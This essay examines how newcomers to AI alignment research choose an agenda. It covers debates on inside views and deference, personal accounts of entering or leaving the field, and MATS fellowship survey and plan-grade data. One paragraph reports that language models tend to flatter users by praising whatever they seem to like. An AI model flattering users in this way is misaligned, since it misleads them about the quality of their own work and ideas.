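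Nanda and Shah disagree about whether a separate period of study is useful. Nanda thinks views mostly grow out of doing research and talking to people. He suggests spending maybe 10% of one's time on strategy and high-level thinking in the long run, and more in the early years, when one is choosing a career. He points out that a doctorate takes several years to give someone an inside view of one narrow subject, and he considers whether AI threatens human existence a much harder question than most thesis topics. By that standard, three months of reading would barely be a start.

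Shah says he formed his views by spending months thinking, mostly alone, although he also read widely and talked to other graduate students. He believes working on a topic gives people a view of that topic but not of the whole problem, since nobody can run experiments on an AI far more capable than today's. Two people's recollections aren't enough to settle this. If Shah is right, though, someone who skips the survey and starts work won't form a view of the whole problem by doing that work.

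### Understanding a view without judging it

Newcomers might avoid the problem by learning what each camp thinks and why, without deciding who is right. Nanda recommended this in his later post. He is more excited by a newcomer who can explain what five leading researchers believe than by one who has confident opinions and only a vague idea of everyone else's. He asks a researcher questions, paraphrases the answers and lets the researcher correct the paraphrase. He also looks for cruxes, which are claims that would change what the researcher chooses to work on if they were false.

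Shah had trouble imagining someone who understands a view well enough to predict what its holder would say about new evidence, yet can't evaluate it. Nanda offered himself as an example. He could see that very capable AI would arrive soon if scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data) continued to hold. He didn't know why people expected them to hold, and he was content to defer on that. Shah answered that this was then the part of the view Nanda could neither understand nor evaluate, and that the uncertainty would carry over into any decision he based on it.

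Shah called the difference mostly semantic, and he is probably right when it comes to choosing a project. Someone who understands everything about iterative alignment except whether progress will be smooth still doesn't know whether to work on it. But they know exactly what they are taking on trust. Unlike someone who has simply adopted the conclusion, they can ask a researcher about that point instead of asking what to work on, and they can notice when new evidence bears on it.

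Paraphrasing a researcher's views back to them can also reveal why they work on an agenda, which is easy to miss in a written guide. Some people work on an agenda because they think it is the most important, and others because it suits them or they enjoy it. Nanda thinks these reasons call for completely different conversations. A newcomer who reads an enthusiast's tutorial as a claim about importance may try to resolve a disagreement that its author never had.

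### Who needs a view of their own

Part of the dispute arises because people are advising different readers. Nanda accepted that he had undersold inside views for people who want to lead research. He had also been writing for people going into policy, operations and community building, where he often saw strong pressure to form inside views. Shah was surprised, because he had assumed the advice was for researchers. For the other roles, he wanted people only to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to a new question.

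In *FAQ*, his career advice for alignment researchers, Shah (2021) separates research leads, who set agendas, from research helpers, who carry out the projects. Leads typically have a doctorate in AI or something similar, though several do not. Kidd thinks leads need to "own" a threat model and a theory of change. Without them, a lead can't adapt when a new kind of AI system changes the risks, or judge whether a project that also helps people build more powerful AI is worth doing. He asks less of contributors and engineers, and says they are easier to find.

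Nanda goes further, saying that someone can be a great research assistant or engineer by finding a smart person they trust and doing what that person thinks best. He would like every researcher with an idea for an agenda to have funding and enough people to carry it out, even when he thinks the idea is bad. People help bring that about when they join the agenda that suits them best and defer to others on whether it is important.

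There is a good argument that grantmakers and government advisers should defer more to others. Good decisions in these roles depend on accurate beliefs, so they should use the best information available, whoever has it. Researchers looking for something new have less need to be right about what everyone already knows, and they benefit from starting with different assumptions from other people. This argument conflicts with *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?*, which gives both groups the same advice.

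Newcomers often don't yet know which of these roles they will have. Someone who begins as an engineer may be leading a team in three years, and even a helper has to choose whom to help. The distinction is a good reason to tell people they can start without an inside view, but it doesn't help them choose a first mentor among several who disagree.

### Whether private reasoning prevents information cascades

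An information cascade occurs when people treat one another's choices as evidence, and those choices rest on little beyond earlier choices. In Nanda's illustration, he works on a topic because one researcher thinks it matters. A second person would not be convinced by that researcher alone, but sees two believers and joins in. A third sees three believers, and the pattern continues, although nobody after the first researcher has added any evidence.

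Counting endorsements can mislead when some endorsers have copied others. As an invented example, suppose the odds that an agenda is worthwhile start at even, and one careful person's approval doubles them. If five people investigate it separately and approve, the odds are 2⁵, or 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If four of them copied the first, the odds are still 2 to 1, or 67%. Someone who hears five endorsements can't tell whether they were independent.

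People who want newcomers to form their own views give this double counting as a reason. But an easier way to prevent it is for people to say when they are deferring. Nanda distinguishes between what his own reasoning leads him to believe and what he believes after taking other people's opinions into account. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, also by tsvibt, suggests that anyone who updates their probability on other people's opinions should also share the probability they had beforehand.

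Knowing each person's starting odds can change the conclusion. Suppose two people both start at odds of 1 to 6 that an agenda will work. The first finds evidence that brings her to 2 to 1, a twelvefold increase. The second, working from separate evidence, gets only to 1 to 2, a threefold increase. If they compared conclusions and met in the middle, the first would become less confident. Yet both sets of evidence favour the agenda, and together they give 1/6 × 12 × 3, or 6 to 1. They can work this out only if each knows where the other started and that neither influenced the other.

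*The problem of graceful deference* gives an example from alignment. In 2016 tsvibt was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and explained this with an argument about understanding which kinds of agent are possible. tsvibt now thinks the honest answer would have been that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting and tsvibt knew mathematics. On tsvibt's account, enough people followed Yudkowsky's lead in this way that the group put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. If they had said they were deferring, others could have examined Yudkowsky's argument instead of facing an apparent consensus.

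Wei Dai, who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy years earlier, objected that these mistakes were visible at the time. He argued that people planning to spend their careers on the problem could have first become experts on the strategic questions and relied less on Yudkowsky. tsvibt replied that each of those questions would take at least a career, and that a young person starting out could not master them all. tsvibt agreed that people should defer less, and reported telling dozens of newcomers so between about 2016 and 2019. But some deference will always remain, and the question is how to limit its harm.

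Dai's objection does expose a weakness in the remedy of being honest about deference. If ten newcomers openly say they are all following one researcher, onlookers will count the evidence correctly, but all ten will still be working on the same thing.

Newcomers who reason privately may still reach similar views if they all start from the same few essays. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, tsvibt recalls newcomers at workshops going from one established expert to another to ask what was important. They were "downloading a consensus", and tsvibt never found a way to make them see it. A newcomer can do the same with a reading list and sincerely believe the resulting view is their own. Conflicting guides give some protection against this because they don't present a single consensus to adopt.

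Pressure to have an inside view can make cascades worse. Nanda took the advice to mean that working on something because smart people endorsed it was "bad and low-status". Anyone who believes that has a reason to hide their deference and offer arguments they picked up afterwards. Other people then mistake the endorsement for an independent one. Programmes could avoid this by telling newcomers that "I'm here because my mentor thinks it matters" is an acceptable answer.

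### Whether people with their own views build on one another

If everyone forms an independent view, the field could end up with many agendas and one person working on each. Soares has claimed that alignment researchers already seem not to build on one another's work, so adding more of them does little to speed up any one approach. tsvibt independently makes a similar claim, that few people study the important questions and that others do not build on what those people share.

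The claim is false for some agendas. Several groups work on mechanistic interpretability and on scalable oversight, and the critiques of sparse coding come from researchers testing one another's methods. Soares might answer that these people cooperate on problems he considers peripheral. His claim would then apply only to the kind of theoretical work that he and tsvibt think most important.

Even there the explanation is open to doubt. If someone has worked in one direction for years and persuaded nobody to join, the direction may not be very productive, or it may be hard to explain or too risky for people who need a salary. The advice to defer as little as possible could also contribute, since people who take it seriously will be slow to adopt anybody else's starting point. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart by counting how many people work on an agenda.

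Kidd sees separate agendas as an advantage. If very capable AI may arrive soon, a few teams may not have time to work through the problems one after another. Pursuing several agendas that would fail for different reasons is also safer than relying on one. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of research leads, and expects good mentors and a group of peers to produce them fastest. Soares and Kidd could both be right if the field lacks small teams. Ten agendas with five people on each would provide the variety Kidd wants and let the members of each team build on one another's work. This would require about four in five newcomers to join someone else's agenda.

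### Deferring on part of the question

Several people in this debate favor mixing deference with independent thought. The most common approach is to defer on which field to enter, then build a view within it. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought it much more important for him to understand how to make progress in interpretability than to have his own forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. Shah called this strategy pretty reasonable, but added that choosing a field is itself important and benefits from a broader view. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda advises newcomers to lean on a mentor and read just a few key papers for their first project or two.

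A newcomer can also reverse the order, using their own judgement to reject agendas that make no sense to them and then deferring when choosing among the rest. This suits someone who can recognise a bad argument but can't rank several plausible ones, which is about as much as a newcomer might be able to do after a month of reading conflicting guides. It also uses the survey to shorten the list, which the ten-researcher case suggests a survey can do. Someone who defers first has less reading to do, but may never hear why other people reject the field they have joined.

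Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, has proposed that people keep their own approach but apply it to problems that others consider important. He starts from the common description of alignment as preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. On Kwa's reading of Kuhn, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people with rival approaches already considered important. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had advised people in such a field to put a lot of effort into explaining their way of seeing things. Kwa instead suggests that they find out which problems other researchers care about and solve some of those. He proposes people from five different camps as judges, including Soares and Jan Leike.

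This would let newcomers use the conflicting accounts to look for problems that appear in several of them. It would also make their results harder for any one camp to dismiss. But the camps disagree about what counts as a solution. A newcomer who found a reliable way to detect hidden objectives in today's models might impress four of the five camps but not Soares, who doubts that such results would carry over. Kwa accepts that people need to develop their own approach on some problems before they can do this. A newcomer could reasonably start with a problem that two or three camps recognise, and look later for one that satisfies all five.

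## What newcomers and mentors say the choice cost them

Some people have publicly described what it was like to choose an agenda, mostly on forums that alignment researchers read. Some found a place in the field, some left, and at least one was still applying. They differ a good deal on how much of the trouble came from conflicting accounts of the problem.

### Choosing while still unsure

Nanda started taking AI safety seriously in his final year as an undergraduate. He accepted the simple argument that something smarter than people is frightening, but he had little idea what alignment researchers did. The experts he consulted contradicted one another, so most clever people were evidently getting the problem wrong, and he was trying to solve it before he graduated.

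Nanda got out of this by giving himself more time. He took a year out and did three internships, on mathematical theory, on fairness and bias, and on interpretability. If none of it worked out, he could still go into finance. A researcher at OpenAI told Nanda that he had also started without clear views and had formed them on the job. At the end of the year Nanda had several offers and joined Anthropic to work on interpretability, though he wasn't sure this was the best option. A few months later he thought it had clearly been a great decision.

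Nanda attributes much of his distress to how he took the advice to form an inside view, and adds that he is an anxious person who handles uncertainty badly. Contradictory experts made forming a view look impossible, but this mattered only because he believed he had to do it alone before he could start work. Someone who heard the same experts and felt free to follow one of them would have had a much easier year.

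Shah's months of thinking mostly alone seem to have gone well, though he also had advisers to teach him how to do research. When he described this, Nanda replied that he himself would find it hard and exhausting, and that his own advice might not suit everyone. A graduate student can spend months reading without giving up a salary, but many newcomers can't.

### What the texts leave unsaid

One newcomer was confused when he first read posts about particular proposals, because the writers assumed background knowledge he didn't have. He cleared up much of his confusion by talking to people, especially at the Refine training programme, and then wrote the introduction he had wanted.

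Some of what he spells out is the kind of AI a writer has in mind. Early writers often pictured a "seed AI", a program that becomes extremely capable by repeatedly improving its own source code. Later writers mostly assumed that developers would reach extremely capable AI by scaling up deep learning. A newcomer who reads both kinds of post may not realise that they are about different machines. The new introduction still left one reader, who was trying to work out where their own research fitted in, asking why seed AI mattered so much when it sounded like a computer virus.

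Anyone who can ask a researcher can easily clear up this sort of confusion, but Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist in Finland, mostly couldn't ask one. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), she describes encountering the subject over about four years through a local effective altruism group, a club for people who want to use evidence and careful reasoning to do good. When a philosophy student she didn't know well recommended papers by the researcher Paul Christiano, she looked him up and found *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It read to her like a list of ordinary good practice in machine learning, and she couldn't see why anyone needed to write it down.

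For a while she thought "AI" was two words with the same spelling. At work it meant statistical models that needed data and often disappointed people, and in the club it meant something immensely powerful with no such limits. She dropped this theory when she saw an advertisement for a bootcamp for AI safety enthusiasts that taught much the same things she did every day. She then read two books on AI risk and took an introductory course, but still had no coherent view.

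Hyvärinen's difficulty was mainly a conflict between what people in alignment said and what her profession had taught her, so a single agreed reading list might not have helped. She says she also struggled because she couldn't understand why other people were worried, which made discussion hard, and because she liked the group and so was afraid of concluding that the risk didn't matter. She planned to have safer, more personal conversations next.

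### Theoretical work

Around the start of 2022, Chris Leong's *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* described trying to enter the kind of theoretical research associated with MIRI, roughly agent foundations. Most of the obstacles it describes are practical. MIRI was running no internships and publishing less than before. There was no obvious degree and no equivalent of submitting a paper, so a newcomer's work got upvotes instead of expert review. Leong thought the most likely way in was to save enough to live on for three to twelve months. Someone who failed would have skills that hardly any employer wanted, whereas someone who failed at machine-learning safety work could still take a well-paid job in industry.

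Leong was also undecided about whether the research was important, and was pursuing it because it suited him better than the alternatives.

A researcher who replied accepted the list but thought Leong was wrong about the cause. He wrote that most people in this part of the field think most of the others are "going about it all wrong". They can't set an exam or design a degree because they don't agree on which skills matter, and they can't review one another's papers because they don't agree on what good work looks like. MIRI had tried internships and workshops, with disappointing results. He also didn't want to make entry too easy, since a person who can't find their own way in is probably unsuited to research that consists largely of finding new ways to think about a problem.

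If he is right, some of what newcomers blame on missing courses and jobs results from disagreement. But Leong had a good answer, which is that philosophers disagree about fundamentals too and still teach, by exposing students to a wide range of positions. Philosophy also has degrees, journals and salaried posts, so disagreement makes these harder to set up but doesn't rule them out. Leong also thought the obstacles select for people who have savings or happen to live near San Francisco, and he doubted that they select for originality.

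In another reply, a commenter wrote that theorists on the forum mostly write about what is wrong with somebody else's approach, that readers reward this more than a new approach, and that after about twenty such posts a reader can predict the next one. The commenter advised newcomers not to pursue MIRI's attention or a high score on the forum. Another commenter knew several people interested in agent foundations who felt adrift and found it hard to contribute. This commenter recalled a conference session with about twelve discussion tables, almost all of them full, where the agent foundations table had two people.

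### People who left or couldn't get in

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) is the fullest account by someone who left. He had spent four years in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, trying to become an alignment researcher. Christiano paid for nine months of this, and two funds then rejected rmoehn's applications for more. He says lack of money was the main obstacle, followed by weak results, too few relationships with researchers, and gaps in his knowledge of mathematics and machine learning.

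He kept adding to the post, and his view of what had gone wrong changed. Two weeks after publishing, he thought his biggest mistake had been to aim for results and a job before learning the basics. By December he thought projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, "rather than starting from scratch everytime". He also wondered whether he should have worked on programming languages, which already interested him, instead of machine learning, which had seemed more relevant to alignment.

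This looks like the misdirected work that conflicting accounts could cause, but rmoehn doesn't blame them. His timeline suggests he was partly following the jobs, since he started one project to persuade a particular organisation to hire him and another after applying to a different one. But he also says research always left him "full of doubt whether what I'm doing is useful", whereas with software he could tell when it worked. That doubt is much closer to the trouble Nanda had. He left to look for work in software.

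t14n, in *t14n's Shortform*, gave up after several years of looking for research and engineering roles. The post blames a very high bar and a shortage of money to hire anyone below it. In other fields, t14n points out, people of middling skill can earn a salary while they improve. Conflicting reading lists don't come up.

They don't come up in *Prometheus's Shortform* either. Prometheus left a job in cybersecurity in autumn 2022, with a grant to spend a year learning alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later and the field became crowded. Organisations that rejected Prometheus usually reported 400 to 700 applications for each job, which gives an average applicant a 0.25% chance at best. Readers who replied gave contradictory advice on how to enter the field, suggesting AI security, policy, part-time safety work and an ordinary AI job to build skills. One thought most junior people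 should take the ordinary job, and another compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Others left for reasons less related to their choice of agenda. In *Why I am no longer thinking about/working on AI safety*, Koch (2024) describes turning to ending suffering directly. A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on alignment, joined MIRI's research associate programme in its early years to work on the mathematics of decision theory. He found less mathematics than he had hoped, and many email discussions about saving the world, which he tried hard to follow until they overwhelmed him. He left later that year.

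None of these four people says they left mainly because of conflicting accounts of the alignment problem. This is some evidence that such conflicts don't drive many people out, though people who have just run out of money will naturally write about money. A rejection is also easier to notice than the way a year of scattered projects weakened the application.

Running out of money and having trouble choosing can make each other worse. The author of *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, a post from October 2025, models a software engineer in her mid-thirties who takes unpaid time off to apply for safety jobs. Each application has some chance p of success. If she sends λ applications a year, loses c a year while out of work, gains Δ a year from a new job and discounts the future at a rate ρ, she breaks even when

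p = cρ / (λΔ)

Here Δ includes whatever value she puts on doing good. In an invented example, the cost is $100,000 a year, the gain is $50,000 a year, the discount rate is 10%, and she makes 24 applications a year. An offer is then worth $50,000 / 0.10, or $500,000, and she breaks even if each application has a 0.83% chance of success. At that rate, her chance of getting any job after six months and twelve applications would be only about 10%. The author points out that it can be reasonable to make an attempt that will probably fail, so many failures don't show that people were foolish to try.

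The model doesn't include time spent choosing an agenda. If she spends the first two of her six months comparing agendas, she sends eight applications instead of twelve at the same cost, and each now needs a 1.25% chance of success. To break even, the comparison has to make each application 50% more likely to succeed. An undergraduate reading in the evenings loses far less, which fits the author's view that poor career advice does most harm to people in mid-career. Nobody can say whether the real odds are close to these, because the success rates are not available.

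### What mentors notice

People who train newcomers see more cases than any one newcomer does. In *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, Akash and Thomas Larsen (2022) describe mistakes they often see. Some newcomers prepare for too long. They think they must know the literature before having ideas of their own, or they spend years on mathematics and degrees. Akash and Larsen think six months to a year is enough to get near the frontier. Other newcomers start too soon, on a project of three months or more with no clear theory of change, or on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help.

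Another mistake comes from seeing too little disagreement. Newcomers hear that alignment has an "inner" and an "outer" part and try to solve both, without realising that this is one way of dividing the problem and that they could reject it. Reading a second account would have helped them. Akash and Larsen also find that newcomers who don't understand a text tend to conclude that they are stupid, when the writer may have been unclear, confused or wrong. People who read several texts that use the same words differently will have many chances to make that mistake.

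The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that alignment experts tend to assume every newcomer is in their early twenties with no other expertise. He thought people who have already had a successful career might be less likely to doubt their own intelligence or accept a famous researcher's framing, and more likely to believe that their old field would correct everyone's mistakes. He admitted he had done this himself. He may be right in general, but Hyvärinen told herself she was too stupid to work on AI risk even though she knew more about machine learning than the students in her club.

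Another person questioned whether newcomers should aim to get quickly to the frontier of existing work, as the advice assumes, since many researchers who have made important contributions have doctorates and nobody has solved alignment. Akash and Larsen partly anticipate this objection by warning that readers can overcorrect for any of the seven mistakes.

Their post gives no numbers, and mentors often don't learn how their advice turned out. One researcher who went on to work at MIRI has told perhaps ten people to get a job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. The researcher doesn't know whether this worked for any of them, except possibly a few who also ended up at MIRI.

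### Whether language models make comparing cheaper

Most of these accounts date from before people could ask a capable language model to explain a paper. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone entering a field without using one is making a mistake. He thinks language models are very good at lowering barriers to entry and finding relevant literature. He suggests asking a model what is missing from a rough plan, and having it test one's understanding with questions instead of just asking for a summary.

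This should help most with the trouble the Refine participant had. A newcomer can paste in two posts and ask what kind of AI each writer has in mind, or whether "outer alignment" in one means the same as "reward misspecification" in the other. But Nanda is speaking as a mentor and an enthusiastic user, and about learning a field in general. Someone who can summarise ten agendas in an afternoon still has to choose one, and may now worry about ten instead of four.

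His remedy for flattery also needs care here. Models tend to praise whatever the user seems to like, so he tells them he wants harsh criticism and accepts that they may find too many faults. That is fine for improving a draft, but a newcomer who asked only for the flaws in interpretability would get a long list and might abandon the area, even though the same request about agent foundations would have produced an equally long list.

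### How common the trouble is

Shah asked Nanda what fraction of people who try to build inside views have an unhealthy experience. Nanda guessed "maybe 40%". He based this on his own case and on people who had told him they found the process stressful or his posts useful, and he warned of "major selection bias".

The bias could be large. Suppose 40% was simply the share of troubled people among those he heard from. If troubled people were four times as likely as others to get in touch, the true share would be about 14%. If they were half as likely, because many had already given up and stopped reading, it would be about 57%. In general, when the true share is q and troubled people are r times as likely to make contact, the share he would see is

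rq / (rq + 1 − q)

and nobody knows r. Nanda may also have adjusted his guess for this already.

Written accounts have the same problem, because people who give up seldom write about it, and those who do tend to still care what the field thinks of them. Someone who picked an agenda in a week and was happy with it also has little to write about. The accounts do establish that experts who contradict each other can add to serious distress, since Nanda explains first-hand how it happened. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, whose writer had spent two years in the field by early 2025, also lists feeling "paralyzed by uncertainty about what to work on" as a risk of specialising in it. But the writer's own doubts were mostly about whether preventing human extinction would turn out to be good, and the variety of agendas was a comfort, because when people are spread across many of them,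 a person can contribute to the whole without being sure about their own part.

The writers also can't know what would have happened if they had read one clear account instead of several. Course organizers could learn more by using the email addresses they already have to ask everyone who enrolled, including those who stopped attending, what they did next and what got in the way.

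## What the MATS fellowship measured

MATS has asked its fellows many of the questions that personal accounts leave open. Staff surveyed them at the start and end of the programme, had their mentors rate them halfway through, and followed some of them for months afterwards. The most detailed results are for the winter of 2023–24, when 63 people took part. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues work for MATS and end their *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by asking for donations, but they also report many unflattering figures.

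### Mentors first, then fellows

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows. For the winter cohort, its executives considered, among other things, how much each candidate's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what experts they trusted thought of it, and whether it could open up a new way of working. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that the programme would still do some good if several agendas failed. They chose about twenty mentors working on ten agendas, and the mentors then picked fellows to suit their projects.

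MATS spread newcomers across these agendas by deciding how many places each mentor got. But applicants still had to choose which mentors to apply to, which was hard without an agenda already in mind. Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance. Nanda asked them to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Someone undecided between three agendas with tests that long would have spent about 30 hours applying, as long as BlueDot's whole course takes.

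Of the 429 people who applied, 15% were accepted, but the acceptance rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. An applicant who could guess these odds had a reason to prefer some agendas over others, regardless of whether the work would help.

Everyone MATS surveyed had therefore got past the first choice of agenda. The surveys missed people who were still stuck on that choice or had given up. The surveys can show whether the trouble continues once a person has a mentor, but not how many people it kept from applying.

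Fellows still had choices to make about their research after they arrived. Rocket, Gil and colleagues found that in the summer of 2023, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. In the winter cohort, mentors most often shaped a project without dictating it. Nanda's trainees first spent a month preparing, which included discussing whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. They had already applied to work on it when they heard the case against it.

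Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of the winter cohort. One fellow was sure that their research would have been much less valuable if they had worked alone. Another complained of mostly working alone because a mentor had left the direction open-ended. Without MATS, 24% expected to have spent the winter doing alignment research with no mentor. For them, the fellowship replaced the solitary search that Nanda found so hard.

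### What fellows thought they had learned

The winter fellows rated themselves from 1 to 10 on four qualities, once at the start and once at the end. Their mentors used similar scales halfway through.

| Quality | What a 10 meant | Average gain in self-rating | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Can pass as fluent in the agenda of any major alignment organisation | 1.93 | 6.9 |
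| Depth | World-class technical skill in one's own area | 1.53 | 7.4 |
| Research taste | Could lead a research team | 1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | Understands many of the forces shaping AI and has a well-developed case for one's own direction | 1.25 | 7.0 |

To score 10 for breadth, a fellow would have to talk to a researcher from any major organisation and seem to that researcher fluent in the organisation's agenda. This is close to Nanda's paraphrasing exercise. It requires no opinion about who is right, so someone could score 10 and still have no idea which agenda to join.

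The theory of change scale is closer to that decision. A score of 5 described someone with a rough picture of the risks from AI but a weaker grasp of which agendas do the most good. Fellows improved least on this scale. The pattern was similar when MATS asked the summer cohort afterwards how much they had improved. On a scale where 10 meant a great deal, they gave themselves 7.2 for technical skill, about 7 for steering their own research and 5.9 for developing a theory of change.

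By their own account, the winter fellows improved faster at describing the field's agendas than at judging them. The difference could be smaller than it looks, because a point on one scale may not equal a point on another. It could also be larger, because a fellow can move up the theory-of-change scale by learning to defend a direction they have already taken, without getting better at comparing it with the alternatives.

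Fellows may learn to develop theories of change from parts of MATS other than mentorship. Summer fellows who credited their mentors with less of what they got from the programme were more likely to say they had improved at this skill. Rocket and colleagues infer that coaching and other parts of the programme helped. The finding is weak because there were sixty fellows and a number of such associations to look for. It fits the idea that a good mentor mostly saves a newcomer from having to compare agendas.

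None of these gains was measured against a comparison group. Fellows lived and worked for ten weeks among people pursuing ten different agendas, so they would be expected to learn something about them. People who spent the same winter reading on their own would also have learned something, but nobody knows how much. The standards fellows used to rate themselves can also change. A few gave themselves lower marks at the end, and Rocket and colleagues suggest that some of them had discovered how little they knew at the start.

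One summer fellow had a simpler explanation for the falls in breadth. MATS had led this person to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely, so their knowledge of the major agendas might really have got worse. A MATS staff member agreed that forgetting could well explain the falls, because that cohort had first rated themselves just after finishing a general course. If this is right, within a couple of months of choosing an agenda, newcomers forget some of what they learned by surveying the field. That knowledge may already have helped them choose, but they won't have it if they later want to switch.

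### Teaching the wider picture

MATS tried two ways of giving every fellow a general view of the field. In summer 2023 it used an existing course, Alignment 201, which trainees were supposed to discuss over four meetings before their research began. About a quarter of the 69 trainees attended none, and only about 15% attended all four. Those who rated the course gave it an average of 6.8 out of 10. Its net promoter score (the percentage of people who give a 9 or 10 minus the percentage who give 6 or less) was −18, compared with +69 for the programme as a whole.

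Mentors were part of the reason. Many had their own reading lists, and some told fellows to give Alignment 201 a lower priority. This was reasonable from the mentor's side, because studying other people's agendas left fellows less time for the mentor's. But a newcomer who defers to a mentor may also let the mentor decide whether they look at the alternatives.

MATS also held 23 talks by visiting researchers that summer. It concluded that attendance was too low to justify such a broad range of talks, and cut the number to 12 for the winter.

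The winter fellows had seven weekly discussions in place of Alignment 201, each on a disputed question that affects which research looks worth doing. The questions included how human-level AI will arise, how hard alignment is and how people should prioritise safety research. Each discussion had a reading list and a facilitator and lasted an hour or an hour and a half. MATS enrolled all fellows unless they opted out.

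The median fellow attended four discussions. When MATS asked how many there should have been, 51% said fewer and 5.7% said many fewer. The other 43% or so were content with the number or wanted more. The median fellow considered the discussions a small part of the programme's value.

One fellow estimated that each took about half a day, including the reading. At that rate, all seven would take three and a half days, or 7% of ten five-day weeks, and the median fellow's four would take 4%. The full series would take less than the 10% that Nanda suggests for strategy, but most fellows still thought it was too much.

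Fellows gave various reasons. They found it harder to spare half a day as deadlines approached, and one would have preferred most of the discussions at the beginning. Another found the discussions basic for anyone who already read the forums. Many wanted better facilitators, one wanted more technical readings, and two thought some of the content would have come up in conversation anyway. Better discussions earlier in the programme might have been more popular.

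The fellows were also the people with the least to gain from comparing agendas. They already had a mentor, a project and ten weeks to finish it, so reading about other agendas could hardly change what they did before the fellowship ended. Their low ratings are therefore good evidence that fellows in the middle of a project don't want a general course, but weak evidence about whether someone who hasn't yet applied should take one.

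It isn't clear that the discussions increased anyone's breadth. The winter gain of 1.93 covers the weeks of the discussions. The summer gain of 1.75 excludes anything fellows learned from Alignment 201, because they first rated themselves after the course. The difference of 0.18 is small, and the two cohorts differed in their members, the number of visiting speakers and the length of the research period (eight weeks in summer, ten in winter). Most of the gain probably came from working alongside other fellows and hearing about their projects. MATS could have learned more by comparing people who went to all seven discussions with those who went to two, but it doesn't report doing so.

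For later cohorts, MATS planned to make the discussions opt-in, move more of them to the start, and train the facilitators better. An opt-in format saves time for people who have already thought about these questions. It works less well for someone who has heard only one account of the problem, because they may not know there is anything to discuss.

### Research plans and what they predict

Halfway through the fellowship, MATS required each winter fellow to write a research plan. Each plan had to set out a threat model, a theory of change to address it, and a project to carry out that theory of change. Ten former fellows graded the plans. The median total score was 76 out of 100, and the median scores for the parts were 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other two.

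So most fellows could give a decent account of why their work mattered when they had to. In the summer cohort, whose plans averaged 74, most of the marks they lost were for the threat model and the theory of change. Some had no further use for the plan and neglected it, and some mentors had encouraged them to neglect it. For the winter cohort, MATS designed the plan around the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for research of this kind. Many fellows reused parts of the plan in their applications, so writing it was much less extra work. Of the 42 who applied to the fund, 30 received money.

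But fellows wrote these plans about five weeks into work on a mentor's agenda. A fellow can more easily write a clear argument for an agenda after joining it, when the mentor can supply the argument. A grader with a marking scheme can tell whether the argument's steps are present and fit together, but not whether another agenda would have done more good.

If the exercise improves judgement, people with better plans might go on to do better research. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) tests this on three later cohorts. It is one of 31 analyses on a website, with no named author or publisher, about how MATS selects fellows. According to the site's overview, dated 10 May 2026, the material consists of application data, mentor evaluations, plan reviews and publication records from five cohorts. Those records must have come from MATS, so MATS or someone working with it very probably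 made the site.

The site's tables are a better guide than its prose, though nobody outside MATS can check them against the original records. The prose describes the summer 2026 cohort as having already run, although that cohort didn't start until June. It also contains a note about saving something to "project memory", which suggests that a language model drafted much of it. In several places the prose contradicts the figures beside it.

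The analysis of research plans uses rank correlations, which would be +1 if ranking fellows by plan grade and by number of papers published gave the same order, and about 0 if the two orders were unrelated. The correlations between plan grade and number of publications were +0.03, −0.04 and +0.04, in cohorts of 76, 100 and 87 people. The commentary calls the publication results "modest but generally positive", which is more favorable than these correlations support.

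For n people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is roughly

1.96 / √(n − 1)

or about 0.20 for a cohort of 100, so one cohort alone could hide a modest link. Averaged with weight for their size, the three come to about 0.01, with a margin of about 0.12. That leaves room only for a weak link.

These figures count against using the plans to predict who will be productive, but they don't show that thinking about a theory of change is useless. The latest of the three cohorts took part in winter 2026 and had barely had time to publish by May. More importantly, a publishable paper may not reduce any risk.

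The correlation between plan grades and mentors' ratings was also low, and fell from 0.23 to 0.11 to 0.06 over the three cohorts. But mentors' ratings also have problems. In these later cohorts, mentors rated four things: skill in the fellow's own area, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds the single combination of the four ratings that captures the most variation between fellows. In four cohorts it captured between 60% and 69% of the variation, compared with about a quarter if the ratings were unrelated.

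Either good fellows tend to be good at everything, or a mentor who admires someone's experiments also gives them high marks for knowledge the mentor has hardly tested. If the winter 2023–24 mentors also gave such untested marks, their average of 6.9 for breadth is a poor check on the fellows' own ratings. An interpretability researcher, for example, rarely has a chance to find out whether a fellow could pass as fluent in agent foundations.

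### The obstacles fellows named

At the start and end of the winter programme, MATS asked fellows what obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety research. Almost every obstacle was less common by the end. The obstacles that declined most were lack of mentorship, lack of collaborators, lack of experience with a specific alignment agenda, and difficulty writing grant proposals. Funding is the only obstacle reported to have grown. Publication record remained the most common, and more than 60% of fellows still named it at the end.

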